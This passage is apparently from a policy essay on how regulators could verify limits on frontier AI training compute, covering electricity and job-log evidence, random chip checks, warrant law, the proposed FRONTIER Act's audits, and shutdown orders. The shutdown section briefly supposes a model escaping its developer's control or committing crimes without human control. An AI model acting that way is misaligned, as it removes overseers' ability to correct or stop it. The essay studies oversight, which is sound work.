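The electricity meter gives the crudest measurement. On the assumptions used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations consumes about 140 gigawatt-hours, including cooling and other equipment. More efficient chips would lower that figure, but an inspector could still rule out such a run at a site that used 5 gigawatt-hours in a year. A 100-megawatt site uses about 880 gigawatt-hours a year, enough for six such runs, but it would use about the same amount if it only selected advertisements, so an inspector couldn't show from the meter that a run had taken place.

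The pattern of power use is more informative. In a training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause together to exchange results, so the whole site's power demand rises and falls. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts when it trained its Llama 3 models. Demand is smoother when a site is answering customers' questions, because they arrive at random times. An inspector who saw large, regular swings would have good reason to ask what was running.

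The best evidence is in the job logs, where the software that shares a cluster among its users records who ran each job, on which machines and for how long. Multiplying the chip-hours by the speed of the chips gives an upper limit on how much computation the job used. The training program usually keeps its own record too, and periodically saves copies of the weights so the developer can restart after a crash.

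Inspectors could check the logs with something like material accounting:

*chip-hours available = customers' jobs + owner's jobs + idle time + repairs*

A site with 50,000 H100s has 438 million chip-hours a year. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million, or 16 percent, so an owner would have trouble passing the run off as idle time. At a cloud company, the billing records would show which customer used the chips.

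### Telling training from other work

The usual proposal for detecting training is to monitor traffic between chips. Chips training one large model exchange data constantly, while chips serving customers can work in small groups that hardly communicate with each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers capping the speed of connections between groups, so that a site could serve customers but not carry out a large training run. The paper finds this promising because existing technology could probably do it and the measurement is relatively hard to fake, but it also sees many drawbacks. An obvious one is that a developer who later wanted to train a model there would have to rewire the site.

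Newer training methods make it harder to distinguish training a model from running it for customers. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Much of the computation goes into producing answers, which is also what a model does for customers. The paper warns that several of its mechanisms depend on the current practice of building language models with one enormous initial run. Yet the main House bill on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, counts reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. Inspectors would therefore have to count the computation used in the kind of training they would find hardest to recognize.

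The most direct check is to repeat part of the training run. The developer hands over the weights saved before and after a segment, along with the data used in it, and the inspector reruns the segment on a trusted machine and compares the results. At the rental price used earlier, repeating a thousandth of a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $170,000. Academic researchers have demonstrated versions of this check on small models. The comparison would be harder at frontier scale, because tiny rounding differences between chips build up and the results never match exactly.

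Rerunning a segment only confirms a run that the developer has declared. To look for undeclared runs, inspectors could pick chips and times at random and ask the operator to show what each chip was doing. A run of 10^26 operations spread over a full year needs about 8,000 H100s. At a site with 50,000, each random check would have a 16 percent chance of landing on one of them, and 30 checks would have a more than 99 percent chance of finding the run. At a site with 700,000, inspectors would need about 260 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding it. These figures assume that a single check reliably reveals what a chip was doing, which nobody has yet shown with an uncooperative operator.

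| Question | Evidence | State of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Are the declared chips present? | Serial numbers, chip identity keys, cameras | In ordinary commercial use |
| Who is using them? | Cloud accounts and bills | In ordinary commercial use |
| How large was the job? | Electricity meters, job logs | Records exist, but no regulator uses them to enforce a limit |
| Was it training? | Power patterns, network traffic | Visible in large runs today; proposed as an enforcement tool |
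| Is the log true? | Rerunning random segments | Demonstrated on small models |
| Can the hardware itself enforce the limit? | Security devices built into chips or attached to them | Proposed |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* groups these methods into six layers, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices, and evidence from people such as whistleblowers, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them at once. This approach is sensible, but the monitoring devices are mostly still designs. If Congress passed a licensing law now, inspectors would have to rely on chip counts, logs and interviews.

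### How often to visit

Inspections about once a year, as in the select agent program, could miss an entire training run at a large data center. A site with 50,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 58 days, and Colossus 1 in Memphis could do it in about ten. An inspector could arrive months after the run ended and would then have to rely entirely on the records.

Nuclear regulators station inspectors on site. Two resident inspectors at each of a hundred data centers would mean 200 people. A government could afford that, but it would not be trivial, since the inspectors would need to understand cluster software. Alternatively, the agency could make the records trustworthy, for example by having each site send it a daily digital fingerprint of its logs, so that any later edit would be detectable. Smaller licensed sites could rely on that, with occasional visits.

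### When an inspector needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, so an inspector normally needs a warrant if the owner refuses entry. The Supreme Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries. In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), a federal agent inspected a licensed gun dealer's locked storeroom without a warrant and found two sawed-off rifles that the license did not cover. The Court upheld the search, reasoning that someone who chooses that business and accepts a federal license knows that inspectors will come.

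*New York v. Burger* (1987) concerned a Brooklyn junkyard where police officers on a routine inspection found stolen vehicles and parts. The Supreme Court allowed the search and set three conditions for inspections without warrants: the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, the inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit their time, place and scope closely enough to substitute for a warrant. The Court also accepted that these inspections may turn up evidence of crime, which matters for a license backed by prison terms.

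Two other decisions limit the exception. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an electrical and plumbing contractor in Idaho turned away a federal workplace safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Court ruled that the inspector needed one. The safety law covered almost every kind of business, and most had no history of close regulation. The Court also held that a company does not consent to searches just by doing business across state lines. But the agency can get a warrant without evidence of a violation if it shows that the visit follows a neutral inspection plan.

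In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a city law that required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. Owners who refused could go to jail without first having a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The Court said it had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and running a car junkyard.

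Data centers are not among the four industries the Supreme Court has identified as closely regulated, and frontier AI has hardly any history of regulation. The best argument for an AI regulator comes from the mining case, *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981). The Court said that the age of a regulatory scheme could not be the only test, because new industries with enormous potential dangers, such as nuclear power, could then never be inspected without a warrant. A court would still want to know whether frontier AI is comparably dangerous, which the two sides dispute.

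Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by making consent to inspection a condition of the license, as the NRC's rules in effect do for reactor operators. *Biswell* supports that approach. The statute should specify who may enter, when, and what they may inspect, because a vague power to look at anything would fail the third condition in *Burger*.

An agency may not need the exception to obtain records, because *Patel* lets officials demand documents by subpoena as long as the company can object before it faces a penalty. Job logs are the most useful evidence in a data center, so subpoenas would cover a large part of an inspector's work. A dishonest operator could use the delay to edit the logs, but the daily fingerprints would reveal the changes. A cloud company's consent might not waive its customers' rights over their own files, so the law should also require consent from any customer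 who rents enough chips to need a license.

The operator of an unlicensed site has not agreed to inspections. In *Burger*, the Court allowed a warrantless search of an unlicensed junkyard, but anyone could see that the business was a junkyard. An unmarked warehouse full of servers is harder to recognize, so agents who want a conviction to stand should get a warrant. To show probable cause, they could use the evidence that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends for finding hidden clusters, such as electricity records, satellite images, infrared images and the records of companies that supply specialized data center equipment. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Court held that the government did not need a warrant to photograph an industrial plant from the air. It is less certain that agents could take infrared images without a warrant, because the Court later required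 one to scan a private home for heat, though a warehouse has weaker protection than a home.

### What makes a compliance regime work

The right to enter is of little use without people who know what to look for and an agency willing to act on it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the research organization RAND, examined seven American regimes that enforce security standards, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. They identified four elements that a successful regime needs:

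- an agency with the authority, money and expertise to run it
- clear security requirements
- a way to verify compliance, such as audits and reports
- enforcement, through penalties or the loss of benefits

Regimes with a weak element had more frequent gaps in security. A compute license would be strong on requirements, because a limit of 10^26 operations is a clear rule even if it is a poor measure of danger. Congress could copy the penalties from the nuclear or pathogen laws. The license would be weak on verification and, at first, on expertise.

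Mitch and colleagues sketch a government-run regime for developers of high-risk models, which would need a new law and a new institute in the Commerce Department. A developer would register its model and assess itself, and the institute would assign it to a risk tier. The developer would then submit a security plan for approval and inspection. Afterwards it would face audits, in-person inspections and quarterly risk reports, and government testers would try to break into its systems, much as the NRC stages mock attacks on power plants. Sanctions would start with corrective action plans and rise through graduated penalties to a suspension of operations.

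That regime aims to stop thieves and foreign governments from stealing or misusing models, so it would not limit how large a model a company could train. Of the four approaches the study compares, it offers the most security and places the heaviest burden on industry. Mitch and colleagues think it is justified if frontier AI could eventually cause a catastrophe, but that lighter options, such as certification run by the industry, may suffice if the risks are smaller. The regime's main lesson for a compute license is the order of its steps. Registration, a security plan and inspection all come before any penalty, so an honest developer has several chances to correct a mistake.

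### Audits in Illinois and Congress

Existing AI laws rely on private auditors rather than government inspectors. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, effective at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

The FRONTIER Act would do something similar nationally. Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on July 23, 2026 as H.R. 9925, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines three tiers of developers, all of which train models with more than 10^26 operations. "Large" developers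 have spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years. For "very large" developers, the thresholds are $10 billion and $5 billion.

Large developers would register each year, pay for an annual outside audit, and send the Commerce Department a quarterly summary of the risks from using their models internally. The registration duty has almost the same wording as New York's, and failing to register would cost $10,000 a day. Frontier developers of any size would have to report serious incidents, such as stolen weights or loss of control over a model, within 72 hours.

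Very large developers would also have to hire an *independent verification organization*, a private body with access to their unredacted records, staff and systems, which would report at least every six months. The bill would require the verifier, but not the developer, to hold a license. A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. That is quick for a regulator, but Colossus 1 could complete nearly a third of a run of 10^26 operations in that time.

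None of this would enforce a limit on compute. The annual auditors would check whether a developer had followed its published safety framework, and the verifiers would check whether the framework was good enough. The bill uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which companies it covers, but it does not direct anyone to confirm a developer's count. It also lets the department raise the threshold but not lower it, although the computation needed to reach a given ability keeps falling.

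The July version of the bill would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including the one in Illinois. It also lacked whistleblower protections, which the bill's predecessor, a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, had included, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the omission is odd, since the bill sets up a confidential channel for any member of the public to report an incident. An employee could use the channel and then lose her job. That would be a serious gap in any inspection system, because engineers at the site are more likely than a visiting inspector to know about an undeclared run.

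The bill has not become law. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that members hoped for a committee vote in September and that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models. But binding legislation stalled that month, while company executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan published a summary of a revised version on November 19. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, and Hashim and colleagues report that it leaves stronger state laws in place.

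Two competing proposals appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. It is a true licensing bill, though private verifiers would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, the closest any proposal comes to the NRC's resident inspectors. It would also let a Commerce Department center set limits on the inputs to frontier development, which presumably include compute, so the evaluators might have to measure training runs. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

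### Expertise and trade secrets

The government would have to compete with AI companies for staff, and the companies pay far more. Private auditors can match those salaries but depend on the industry for income. The FRONTIER Act tries to limit this conflict of interest by barring financial ties between auditor and developer and forbidding payments that depend on the result. The developer would still choose its auditor, though, and an auditor that wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. An agency could remove that reason by assigning auditors itself and charging the developer a fee, much as the NRC charges its license holders for reviews.

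Developers reasonably fear that an inspector who understands a training run could carry its methods to a rival or a foreign government. The bill lets developers restrict annual auditors' note-taking and copying and require them to work on the premises, and it exempts the verifiers' reports from freedom of information requests. Such rules can protect a company's secrets or shield it from scrutiny. The bill sensibly requires the verifiers to disclose in their reports any material limit on their access.

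A compute limit has an advantage over a safety test because an inspector can check the size of a run from chip-hours, power and network traffic, without seeing the training data or the finished weights. Researchers have also proposed hardware that would check a rule inside the data center and report only whether the operator had complied. Until somebody builds such a device and independent experts try to defeat it, inspectors will have to see more than that result.

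### Ordering a shutdown

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and in which the model helps with a weapon, commits a serious crime without human control or escapes its developer's control. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the Secretary could issue one without warning in an emergency. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. The developer could have a hearing within weeks and then challenge a final order in federal court.

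Willfully violating the order would carry up to ten years in prison, the same as unlicensed possession of uranium. The order would also bind anyone who knew of it and helped the developer break it, including a cloud company that kept the machines running. It would apply to altered copies of the model and to later models trained largely on its output.

Representative Ted Lieu's bill would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, letting it order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu hopes Congress will pass the bill before new members take their seats in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

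Orders under the FRONTIER Act resemble the NRC's power to suspend a license more than the government's power to recapture nuclear material in a declared emergency. One cabinet secretary could order an activity stopped without any declaration, but could not take over the model or the site, and the bill provides no compensation. This narrower power seems the better fit for AI, because the government has little need to operate a dangerous model, and officials who could take one over might be tempted to use it.

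Inspectors would still have to confirm that the company had obeyed a shutdown order. When a reactor shuts down, instruments show the power falling, and the fuel stays where it was. With an AI model, inspectors could check the logs and watch the site's power use drop, but another copy might be running in a different data center. The order would work best against a developer that had registered all its sites and never published the weights.
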